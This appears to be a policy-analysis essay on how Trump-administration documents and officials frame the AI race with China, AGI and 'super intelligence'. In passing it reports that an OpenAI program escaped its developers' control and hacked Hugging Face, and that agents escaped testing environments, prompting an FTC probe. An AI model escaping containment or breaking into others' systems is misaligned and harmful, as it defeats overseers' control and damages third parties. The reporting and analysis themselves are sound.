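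This is a theory about market share, and a country can usually win back some of the share it loses. If Indonesia or Brazil chose Chinese chips and models, American companies could return with better or cheaper ones. A business can switch the model behind a chatbot fairly easily, but a government that has built data centers around one company's chips may keep them for years. Standards can last even longer. The plan aims for an "enduring global alliance", so its drafters probably expect early sales to create some lasting loyalty.

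The plan says that exports will keep American allies from becoming dependent on rivals. It doesn't argue that market share would help the US reach AGI, but an official who thought AGI would be decisive could support the export program for that reason too. Foreign sales bring in revenue for computing power and research, which might help a company reach AGI first.

The plan's support for open-weight models also fits the market theory. Anyone can download and modify these models, including people in China. The plan values them partly because they could become global standards. A government that expected the best model to decide the future of world power would hesitate to encourage companies to give it away. However, the plan lets developers decide whether to release their models, and a company could release a weaker model while keeping its best one.

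Some of the third pillar is about denying technology to adversaries. That means turning away customers, which fits a strategic reading of the race better than a purely commercial one. According to the plan, advanced computing power enables "novel military capabilities". The plan recommends new controls on parts for chip-making machines and exploring ways to verify where chips are. It also raises the possibility of tariffs on allies that supply what the United States refuses to sell.

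### Testing, biosecurity and foreign laboratories

Other recommendations treat AI as more than a product to sell. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It assigns testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of Biden's AI Safety Institute, which would work with the developers. Like Biden's policy, the plan describes no power to block a release.

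The AI Action Plan says American models should be tested because, with the United States currently in the lead, their risks offer "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The drafters therefore expected rivals to reach the current American level soon. Such a lead gives the United States time to prepare for those risks, but it is hard to see as decisive unless the drafters thought that some later breakthrough would be much harder to copy.

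The plan describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan recommends a program on interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside), control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

The plan calls for much the same research as researchers who worry about loss of control, though it doesn't discuss systems that resist correction. Its stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake, so understanding them better would let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential". Officials made a similar case for Biden's memorandum, arguing that safety helps agencies adopt AI faster.

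The plan uses some of its firmest language on biosecurity. Because AI could help people make dangerous pathogens, the plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It calls for enforcement rather than relying on voluntary promises alone, which is unusual in a document that mostly recommends removing rules.

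The plan also directs intelligence agencies to collect information on "foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security. The Pentagon would get priority access to computing power in an emergency, so it could fully use AI "during a significant conflict". New data centers for secret work would have to resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan clearly treats a rival's model as something that could be a military problem, but it doesn't specify how large a problem, or whether the United States could catch up.

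At most, then, the plan can be read as warning of strategic loss. Its main argument, about customers and standards, describes an economic setback, and its military passages go a step further. Only the "unchallenged" dominance in Trump's quotation suggests something more lasting, but there he is stating a goal, and he doesn't say what would follow if the country missed it.

### How analysts read the mixture

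The Atlantic Council wrote that the plan "hasn't resolved" the question of what the United States is racing toward. It compared the race to the one between Britain and Germany to build ever bigger battleships before the First World War. Each country believed that winning one great naval battle would decide its economic survival, and industry encouraged the competition until it no longer matched real security needs. The Atlantic Council said the plan's first pillar fits "AI as a normal technology", the view that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

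Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the plan "a corporate giveaway" that put profits before public safety, according to Good Morning America. Some evidence supports this criticism. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, helped put on the launch event. The next day, the White House collected praise from technology companies, including a statement by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that America's "unique advantage" over other countries was President Trump. Nvidia would profit from more data centers and more exports.

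But parts of the plan would burden industry. New export controls would reduce some companies' sales, and mandatory DNA screening would impose costs on others. The administration also wanted to buy language models only from developers that kept them free of "ideological bias". One contributor to the Brookings discussion called this "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document mostly about removing regulation.

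The plan reads differently without its introduction. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the recommendations but not the opening pages about the race. Its summary lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the priorities, and doesn't mention dominance. The safety measures are a real part of the plan, but most are research and testing programs, and their effect depends on money and staff.

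In CSIS's *Experts React*, Navin Girishankar praised the plan's ambition but had questions about its execution. Cameron Kerry saw a problem with the export strategy itself. In the Brookings discussion, he said the plan would add "fuel to the sovereign AI fire", meaning other countries' desire to control their own AI. If he is right, an aggressive American sales campaign could drive away some of the customers the United States wants, even if China does nothing.

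### A Manhattan Project for science

Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump ordered a national research program in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order says that the country is in "a race for global technology dominance" and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration compared the program in scale to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

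Trump's order credits the Manhattan Project with helping to win the Second World War, and also with laying the foundation for the Energy Department and its laboratories, which would run the new program. The comparison might suggest that Trump saw AI as a decisive weapon that would give one country an overwhelming advantage, as the atomic bomb did, but the rest of the order doesn't support that reading.

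The Department of Energy would connect government supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, where it would train models for particular sciences and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. It had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department said the aim was to double the "productivity and impact" of American research.

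Trump's program applies AI to science, and the order doesn't direct anyone to build AGI. This differs from the race to superintelligence for which Sullivan and Feldman would later consider a new Manhattan Project. The order doesn't mention China, and it invites proposals for international scientific collaboration. The program's demonstration depends on funding from Congress. Automated research might speed up AI development, since semiconductors are one of the priority fields, but the order doesn't say that this would decide the race.

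In December 2025, Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It says that leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains", but doesn't name the domains.

### Economics as "the ultimate stakes"

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) makes AI part of Trump's wider foreign policy. One core national interest it lists is ensuring that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". This is close to the Action Plan's account of what the race is for.

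The section on Asia discusses China under the heading "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes". It calls for fairer trade and a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", and projects that the American economy will grow from $30 trillion to $40 trillion in the 2030s. A government that thought China was about to gain permanent power over the United States through AI probably wouldn't describe the rivalry this way.

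The next page goes further, listing AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power". If so, falling behind in AI would be at least a strategic loss, though AI is only one of the technologies listed, and the proposed response is to invest in research.

The strategy says that the country's survival as an independent republic comes "first and foremost", and calls control of the border fundamental to that survival. Its passages on AI don't link the technology to national survival or mention AGI.

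The strategy also seems to conflict with the Action Plan, which four months earlier had announced a race for "global dominance" in AI. The strategy says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and must stop others from achieving it. The two can be reconciled if dominance means having the leading industry and domination means ruling other countries, but a Chinese official reading both documents might not be reassured by that distinction.

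### AGI enters a strategy document

On 18 August 2026, the White House published the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires and which names AGI. It was the first document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). Trump hadn't yet renamed AI "super intelligence", so the text uses the older terms.

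The strategy mentions AGI once, without defining it. It lists AGI with biotechnology and quantum technology among the technologies that might transform security, and says that "approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It describes the implications and timing of all these technologies as uncertain.

The strategy doesn't specify whether the "threats" would come from a rival's AGI or from a system that no one controls. It recommends that the United States lead in these technologies to reduce the chance of being surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere, and it rules out "halting technological progress". Biden's officials had also worried about surprise, but their public memorandum never connected that worry with AGI.

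The same strategy describes technological resilience as a hedge against changes that could "upset strategic stability". Nuclear planners use "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side gains by attacking first. Losing that balance would be grave and might be permanent. But the warning covers emerging technologies in general, and the strategy doesn't predict that AGI would upset the balance.

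Its goals for military AI are modest. It calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomous systems. It uses the phrase "global technological dominance", which Trump's Action Plan had made an American goal, for the aim of China's policy of combining civilian and military technology.

The strategy also allows for agreements with rivals. It says that "cooperative mutual restraint" can sometimes deny competitors an advantage and save American resources, and gives the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples. It tells agencies assessing emerging technologies, including AGI, to consider where restraint would serve American interests. It doesn't propose a limit on AI, and it says the country must stay ready in case others break their promises.

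### The official texts compared

| Text | Goal | What it says about a rival getting ahead | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Leadership in AI | Losing the edge would "greatly harm American national security" | Not mentioned |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Global dominance" in AI | Other countries may "turn to our rivals" | Not mentioned |
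| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | "Global technology dominance" | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | American technology and standards that "drive the world forward" | No country may become "so dominant that it could threaten our interests" | Not in its main passages on AI |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Decisive and enduring AI advantage" | Not stated | Not mentioned |
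| Science and technology strategy, August 2026 | "Competitive advantage" in military AI | A breakthrough could catch the country by surprise | Mentioned once, as a source of opportunities and threats |

Biden's memorandum is still the most explicit of these texts about the consequences of falling behind in AI. Trump's documents set more ambitious goals but mostly leave the consequences of missing them implicit. If the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards and gains the economic and military benefits, a Chinese victory would presumably give both to China. Little in the wording suggests that China would keep them permanently, except for the word "enduring" in NSPM-11.

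## What has President Trump himself said about superintelligence and China?

Since 2024, Trump has told podcasters, reporters and foreign leaders that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. By 2026 he had shortened the argument to a slogan, "whoever wins AI wins". He came close to describing defeat once, in a prepared speech in July 2025, but did not say whether the loser could recover.

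### The 2024 campaign

Trump sounded more worried about AI as a candidate than he later did as president. In February 2024 he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because there was no real solution to it. His example was a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. He was afraid of deception, not of machines escaping human control.

In a June interview with Logan Paul, Trump called AI a "superpower" and said he found it unsettling. He also said the country had to take the lead over China and be careful. He reasoned that the technology would arrive whatever anyone did, so the United States had better be first. On that reasoning, an American slowdown would only change who builds it. Most of what he says about AI still rests on the premise that it is inevitable, though he has seldom defended that premise.

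### DeepSeek and the summit of July 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Speaking to House Republicans in Florida that day, Trump called the model "a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also thought it was good news, since American companies could copy the methods and get the same results for less money.

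Trump responded mildly to the first clear sign in his second term that China was close behind. He drew a lesson about costs, whereas someone who believed that a small lead in AI would permanently settle the balance of power should have been alarmed. The episode is only modest evidence of what he believed, because he may have wanted to calm the markets and DeepSeek's model was nowhere near AGI.

Trump gave his longest speech on AI on 23 July 2025, at the event where he signed three executive orders to accompany the Action Plan. He spoke for about 54 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Speech* (2025). Two of his remarks are more useful for understanding what he thinks than his widely reported declaration that America would win the race.

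In one remark about losing, Trump said that Americans would not live on a planet controlled by the algorithms of adversaries whose values and interests were contrary to their own. Being controlled by an adversary is worse than losing customers to one, so this is at least a strategic loss. He didn't explain how the control would work or whether people could later throw it off. Chinese chatbots that shape what people read would give Beijing influence, while Chinese systems that run other countries' power grids and weapons would give it something closer to command. The remark sounds more like a speechwriter's than his own, and he did not return to the idea in his best-known remarks of 2026.

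Trump also told the audience that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence", that the technology was really "pure genius", and that somebody should change the name. It sounded like a joke, though he insisted he meant it.

### From the United Nations to CNBC

In September 2025 Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly an AI system that would check whether countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons, and he hoped the UN could play a "constructive" part, as dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations* recounts. He said people thought AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. A year later he told the same assembly that people who warned of AI's dangers were spreading a scare. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in 2025 he wanted to use AI to enforce limits on weapons and had not offered to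 limit AI itself.

Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that "AI is bigger than the internet" and that he had never seen anything like it. He said the country with the best AI would "really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one". He wanted some guardrails but "as little as possible", and said the government quickly stopped a "bad player" when it saw one.

Most of the interview, as the news agency IANS reported it, was about building infrastructure. Trump said the country needed to double its electricity supply for the AI industry alone. He took credit for letting companies build their own power plants beside their data centers, and said that without that idea "we would be in last place".

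That boast is hard to reconcile with a belief in a decisive lead. If one permitting policy made the difference between first place and last, then positions in the race can change quickly, and a country that fell behind could presumably recover by adopting a better policy. Trump can't have meant "last" literally, since China was the only other country near the frontier. But the exaggeration shows that he thinks countries win the race by building plants faster than their rivals.

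He described computer chips in the same way. Taiwan had taken almost "100 per cent of the business", he said, but he predicted that American factories would be making 40 to 60 percent of the chips by about the time he left office. In his account, the United States had lost a vital technology and would win much of it back within a few years.

He went further in *Trump*, an undated clip on the video site Grabien, calling AI possibly the biggest thing to have happened "for literally hundreds of years" and "mostly good". He also suggested that China might be behind some of the local opposition to data centers. He said many people believed the Chinese were spending a lot of money to promote the message "Don't build" because China was losing. He offered no evidence in the clip. The accusation was convenient, since residents have their own reasons to object, including farmland, water and electricity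 bills.

The same clip has an early version of the slogan, "whoever wins the AI race is going to win AI", which is circular if taken literally.

### A weekend in Ireland

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the AI industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day in Ireland, where Trump was visiting for a golf tournament at his Doonbeg resort, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation.

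Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" on the technology but didn't name any. He blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces", whom he didn't identify, and said they were "bringing up things that won't happen".

When asked about safety, Trump answered by talking about China. His slogan works as an argument against American companies slowing down alone, but it gives no reason to oppose a slowdown that China joins. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, proposed a joint slowdown on television that same Sunday. He said that a race with China could be equally dangerous and that it should be easy for the two countries to agree to slow down together, though "easy" seems optimistic.

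It is also unclear who the negative forces were. The people who had started the argument that weekend ran the leading American AI companies, and they had more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone. A cynic could say they wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors, as Vance had suggested in Paris, but Trump didn't make that argument.

Later on Sunday a reporter asked Trump whether he was trying to minimize the risks. "I'm not downplaying," he said, adding that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". On the flight back to Washington, according to AsiaOne, he repeated his line about whoever wins AI, which he had now used at least twice in a day.

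Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made a similar case on television that day. If the United States lost its edge over China, he said, "that would be a national security threat". Johnson was also imprecise, but unlike Trump in his slogan, he described losing as a security threat.

Six days later Trump promised to set up an "AI Force". He compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, and said he would also appoint an AI czar (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He promised on Truth Social not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). He said the government would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows", but would also be "looking for BAD" (Graham, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, 2026).

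### The speech of 22 September 2026

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly three days after that post. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the meeting by calling for the "responsible pacing of AI" and warning about killer robots. According to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), Guterres had a new report from a UN scientific panel on AI agents and the loss of human control, which found a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Leaders of more than 20 countries had also called for binding safety measures. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor China had joined them.

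AI was a small part of Trump's speech. He spoke 5,230 words in almost 38 minutes, by Roll Call's count, and the passage on AI was a little over 400 words. He reached it about half an hour in, after immigration. The Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI third, after Iran and Ukraine.

The longest published text of the passage is in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In it Trump makes five moves:

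1. He says the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.
2. He renames the technology, because "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake, and it is not fake". All American documents will use the new term, and he hopes the rest of the world's will too.
3. He says that those who predicted death from global warming now claim that AI "is going to kill us all".
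4. He repeats his slogan with the new name, so that whoever wins "SI" wins, and says the United States leads China "by a lot".
5. He promises to encourage the industry, which will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and to have the Justice Department watch it closely.

Stan (2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*) looked for a transcript that day, but the White House had not published one. News outlets printed different versions of what Trump said.

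| Part of the passage | In Slashdot's text | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The object of the "globalist scheme" | "to control for the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much now" | "to control... artificial intelligence" (AFP) |
| The renaming | "hereinafter officially called super intelligence" | "Now here and after officially called super intelligence" (Borenstein) |
| The slogan | "whoever wins super intelligent", marked as a slip | "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Fox News, as Stan quotes it) |
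| The technology's challenges | "super intelligence is no exception" | "superintelligence is no exception" (Borenstein) |

Most of these differences are harmless, but the last one matters for anyone who quotes the speech. Nobody in the hall could hear whether Trump was using one word or two, and "superintelligence" as one word already had a much narrower meaning. A reader who sees the one-word spelling might think he told the world's governments that superintelligence brings challenges, when he was talking about AI of every kind.

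Reuters paraphrased Trump as repeating his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax. He had directly called them a hoax before. In Slashdot's text of the later remarks, he makes much the same insult less directly, using "hoax" for stories about Russia and Ukraine and saying the same group of people is behind the AI warnings.

### Robots and global warming

At the UN, Trump came closest to arguing against the warnings about AI when he compared them to warnings about climate change. He said that certain people had once predicted everyone would be "dead in 12 years", that nobody died, and that the same people now predict a disaster from AI.

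The premise is wrong. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which estimated how long the world had before warming passed 1.5 degrees Celsius. The report said that extreme weather would become more dangerous and that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million early deaths over the following 82 years, but it didn't predict that everyone would die. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but US government data show that it warmed by 0.45 degrees Celsius in the past 12 years.

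The claim about the "same people" is partly true, since Guterres has warned the assembly about both climate change and AI. But it doesn't describe Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had all backed a slowdown ten days earlier because of what their own industry was building. Even if every climate scientist had been wrong, that would not be evidence about whether engineers can control a very capable machine. The climate comparison also doesn't address the hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI program that escaped its developers' control. Clément Delangue, from Hugging Face, was due to take part in the next day's Security Council meeting on AI.

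Henry Hoffmann, chair of the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticized both Trump and Guterres. He told Borenstein that one made AI into "a science-fiction movie", the other treated it as "a nonissue", and both were pushing people to pick a team. He wanted a debate about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. His criticism is a little unfair to Guterres, whose call for pacing and extra safeguards was at least the start of such a debate.

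Trump left room for some control at home. He said that law enforcement agencies "will rein things in if we have to" and that the Justice Department had already acted "very powerfully", though he didn't name the case. A few sentences later he said that the government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The two statements are consistent if he means that prosecutors should pursue particular offenders without slowing the industry. Prosecution could deal with a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank, but it would be less useful against a system that no one controls, because the police usually arrive after the damage and there may be nobody to arrest.

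### Does the new name express a belief about AGI?

Trump's renaming could look like he was announcing that AI will soon surpass people. "Super intelligence" is the AI companies' term for what they hope to build after AGI, and he chose it in a month when the companies' leaders were asking for time to make it safe.

Trump's stated reason for the name "super intelligence" was a complaint about marketing. He objected that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, although in "artificial intelligence" the word means only that people made it. He applied the new name to everything the old one covered, which includes a program that sorts mail as well as a system that outthinks every scientist alive, so his use of it doesn't show which kind of system he expects.

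Trump had already asked for a name change in July 2025, for almost the same reason, and he preferred the word "genius" then. He had evidently disliked "artificial" for at least 14 months, even as the technology changed enormously. At the UN he also treated the new name as a test of his influence. "Let's see if I have any power," he said. "Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

By September 2026 Trump had heard a great deal about superintelligence from people who meant it literally, and he may have adopted some of their expectations along with their vocabulary. He said that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he didn't say that it would match or surpass human beings, or give a date by which it might. On this evidence, the name reflects his taste in words and his enthusiasm for the industry, and probably not a belief about AGI.

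The change makes officials' statements harder to interpret. Before September 2026, an American official who mentioned superintelligence was making an unusual claim about the future, but since then the official may just be using the president's preferred term for AI. For example, when Trump's "AI Force" took shape in October, it was called the Super Intelligence Force, although its job is to coordinate ordinary AI policy.

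### Reactions to the speech

Borenstein noticed that the foreign leaders who spoke after Trump that day kept saying "artificial intelligence" instead of using the new name. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, called AI the most consequential technology in human history but drew the opposite conclusion from Trump. He said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate.

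China's foreign ministry was more polite, saying on 26 September that it "respects" Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to his use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Xi was due at the White House that month, and the polite response required no concession from Beijing. It doesn't commit China to using the term or show whether Chinese officials think the United States is far ahead.

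Lance Ulanoff, a columnist at TechRadar, thought the renaming distracted people from the real message, that Trump doesn't want anyone to regulate the technology. Stan agreed that the policy was in the sentences around the new name. They are right about the emphasis. Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" was the only point in the speech where he told other governments what the United States would refuse to do, and a reader who remembers only the name will miss it. They might have made more of his remarks about law enforcement, which show that he objects mainly to international control and to rules that slow companies down.

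Trump has since been willing to talk about rules with China. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. He had mentioned equally vague guardrails in Ireland, but had not called them "joint". Two months after rejecting global control of AI before the UN, he had accepted, in principle, a limit shared with China, the one country he says he has to beat.

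### What does the winner win?

The phrase "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't specify what the winner gets or how long they keep it, so each of the four readings adds a different assumption to Trump's words.

To frame losing the race as an *economic setback*, Trump would need to say that the prize is markets and growth. He came closest when he compared AI to the internet and the Industrial Revolution in 2026, and when he answered a CNBC question about the race by talking about power plants and chip factories.

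Trump's remarks count as describing a *strategic loss* only if they describe damage to American power. His July 2025 line about adversaries' algorithms does, but he didn't repeat it in the CNBC interview, in Ireland or at the UN in 2026.

Trump has said that there will be a winner. This is compatible with a *decisive lead*, but to claim one, he would also need to say that the loser could never catch up. A winner may have to compete again, as a football team does the season after it wins a championship.

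Trump denies one existential risk, that AI will wipe out humanity. He hasn't said that a Chinese lead would end the American state, although a planet controlled by hostile algorithms might threaten a free republic.

### Belief or habit?

Several things suggest that Trump does believe in a decisive lead. He has called AI the biggest thing in centuries. He has repeated the slogan to American reporters and to an assembly that included both allies and Chinese diplomats, so he wasn't saying it only to friendly audiences. He also took a political risk in September 2026 when he rejected a slowdown, citing China. AI was unpopular, the midterm elections were weeks away, and some of the industry's own leaders had made a slowdown easier for him to defend.

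These points show that Trump cares a great deal about being first, but not that he thinks first place lasts forever. His other remarks suggest that he doesn't. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but the United States and Germany later overtook it. China built its own giant companies on the internet, which Americans had created. If AI is a larger version of these changes, a country that comes second will lose a lot but can still recover if it is determined.

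Trump says that the United States leads by a lot and also that it can't slow down, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Vance had told Glenn Beck that nobody who claims a huge lead should be believed. If the lead is as big as Trump says, the country could spend a few months on safety tests and still be ahead. If it can't, the lead must be easy to lose, and being ahead today does little to decide the outcome. Someone who believes in self-improving AI could reconcile the two claims by arguing that the lead is fragile now but will become permanent once somebody reaches AGI. Trump hasn't made that argument or mentioned any point at which the race would end.

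He would also have trouble making it while dismissing the fears of people like Coxon. An AI that could give one country lasting power over all the others would have to be extraordinarily capable, and the more capable it is, the harder it is to dismiss the worry that its owner might lose control of it. Someone could still expect such a powerful AI to be obedient, but Trump speaks as if the danger were silly. That is easier to understand if he is thinking of a very profitable industry rather than a new kind of mind.

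The simpler explanation is that this is how he talks about competition. He opened the same UN speech by saying that the United States was "leading in virtually everything", and he describes trade, factories and elections as contests with winners and losers. He has used that language about AI since his first month back in office, when he told an industry shaken by DeepSeek to compete to win. This explanation fits the evidence better than a theory about AGI does, though the line about adversaries' algorithms leaves some doubt.

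## What have David Sacks and other Trump officials said about AGI and the American lead?

Trump's advisers have explained the race with China in more detail than he has. Most describe the prize as economic and military leadership, and they disagree about whether AGI is close. David Sacks, the White House AI "czar" until March 2026, has given the fullest account. He denies that any company is about to leap ahead to AGI, but he says every month of the American lead counts.

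### What Sacks thinks the winner gets

Sacks opened the Action Plan's launch event on 23 July 2025 by saying that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable" (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*). "Unthinkable" is alarming but doesn't specify what the consequences would be. He was more specific on CNBC that month, when he said the AI race mattered more than the space race because it would determine which countries were superpowers. This is at least a claim of strategic loss, since a country that stops being a superpower loses more than markets.

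Sacks gave his reasons at length on 16 December 2025, in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). Hewitt, a conservative radio host, said that there was no silver medal in AI and that the United States must not come second. Sacks agreed. Hewitt then asked why a country that fell behind couldn't catch up, and whether the first to make the breakthroughs would gain an exponentially growing advantage.

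That question resembles the argument from self-improving AI. Sacks answered "that's possible" and moved on to reasons he seemed to find more convincing. He said that technology leaders build "moats" in business or through research, and that the company with the most apps and developers on its platform locks its users in. If China built the biggest ecosystem, he said, the whole world would use Chinese technology, and Chinese values would spread with it.

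Lock-in can last for decades, as Microsoft's hold on office computers has. But it isn't always permanent, and Microsoft's hold didn't carry over to smartphones. Sacks said only that it is "hard to catch up" after falling behind, so his account best fits a strategic loss. The closest he came in the interview to endorsing a decisive lead was saying "that's possible."

When Hewitt asked what AI would do for national security, Sacks first said the United States couldn't remain the world's leading economy without being number one in AI. He then said AI would be the brain of future drones and would guide missile defenses, and that future wars might be "algorithm wars". But he called the popular comparison with nuclear weapons "highly overstretched", arguing that AI is first of all a consumer technology and that anyone can have the best models on a phone.

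### His argument against a sudden leap

Sacks had dealt with AGI more directly in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X, in a post reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). His reasoning went as follows:

1. The "doomers" expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves the others "in the dust" and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence.
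2. If a take-off were under way, the leader would pull further ahead and nobody could overtake it.
3. In fact the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, and companies keep leapfrogging one another with new versions. Each model is also developing its own strengths, in coding or mathematics for instance, and none is becoming all-knowing.
4. A take-off is therefore not happening.

Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". He said five American companies were competing at the frontier, which helped the country win the race and kept any one of them from dominating. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, found it unclear which five he meant, since at least eight firms could claim a place. Sacks also described AGI as "overhyped". He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat most summaries of his position leave out.

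The argument is sound as a description of August 2025, because rivals could not have kept matching a company that already had a runaway lead. It is much weaker as a forecast. Under the theory Sacks was attacking, the leap starts only when AI can do most of the work of AI research. Before that point, people who expect a take-off and people who don't would both predict close competition, so seeing it isn't evidence for either view. The comparison also covers only released models, and a laboratory using a much stronger model for its research might prefer not to release it.

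Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded from the post that the fear of one model dominating all others looked far-fetched. That is a slightly stronger claim than Sacks made, given his caveat.

### How the argument has aged

Competition among the leading models stayed close in 2026 and now included a Chinese company. On 16 July, Beijing-based Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). This supports what Sacks had said about leapfrogging, because a leader in the middle of a take-off shouldn't have lost even in one area, though one coding result doesn't show that Moonshot had caught up overall.

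Later events have undercut other parts of the post. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and he told Hewitt that a chatbot was "like a better web search" without a mind of its own. By October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. An agent can escape while pursuing a goal that people gave it, if it chooses steps they didn't foresee. If it then breaks into someone's computers, the harm to them is much the same whether or not it has a mind of its own or picks its own final objective.

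His point about consumers has also weakened. In June 2026, Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". The week before, Trump had signed an order inviting companies to share certain advanced models with the government before wider release. That arrangement makes sense only if the public sometimes can't yet use the most capable model.

On jobs, Sacks has pointed to the current labor market. He told Hewitt about a Yale study that found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, and in June he cited the 172,000 jobs added in May. Lichtenberg had mentioned contrary evidence, a survey in which layoffs rose 140 percent in July 2025, with nearly half of them connected to AI and other technology. Employment data can show that AGI, a machine able to do almost any job, hasn't yet reached the workplace, but not how close laboratories are to building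 it.

Progress in 2026 supports Sacks's claim that nobody had pulled far ahead, at least among released models, but not his broader suggestion that AI would remain a tool that does nothing until someone prompts it.

### The "Orwellian" danger

Sacks dismissed the fear of a rogue superintelligence. He thought the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power" in which companies' safety teams become instruments of government censorship. His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents about how the social network had moderated posts and dealt with officials before Elon Musk bought it. He argued that several strong companies would make such control harder, whereas winner-take-all competition was "more likely to produce Orwellian outcomes".

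This danger comes from Americans, and it could arise without China being ahead or an AI escaping anyone's control. In 2026, Vance had a similar worry about surveillance.

Sacks's hope that the United States will dominate AI globally is hard to reconcile with his fear that a single company will dominate it at home. He approvingly quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected many models of similar strength to produce "a balance of power". If a balance among American companies protects people from domination, a balance among countries might do the same, and Trump's policy of global dominance would upset it. Sacks would presumably reply that an authoritarian government can't be trusted to take part in such a balance. That is reasonable, but it depends on the character of the Chinese state, and he hasn't explained why foreigners should feel equally safe under American dominance.

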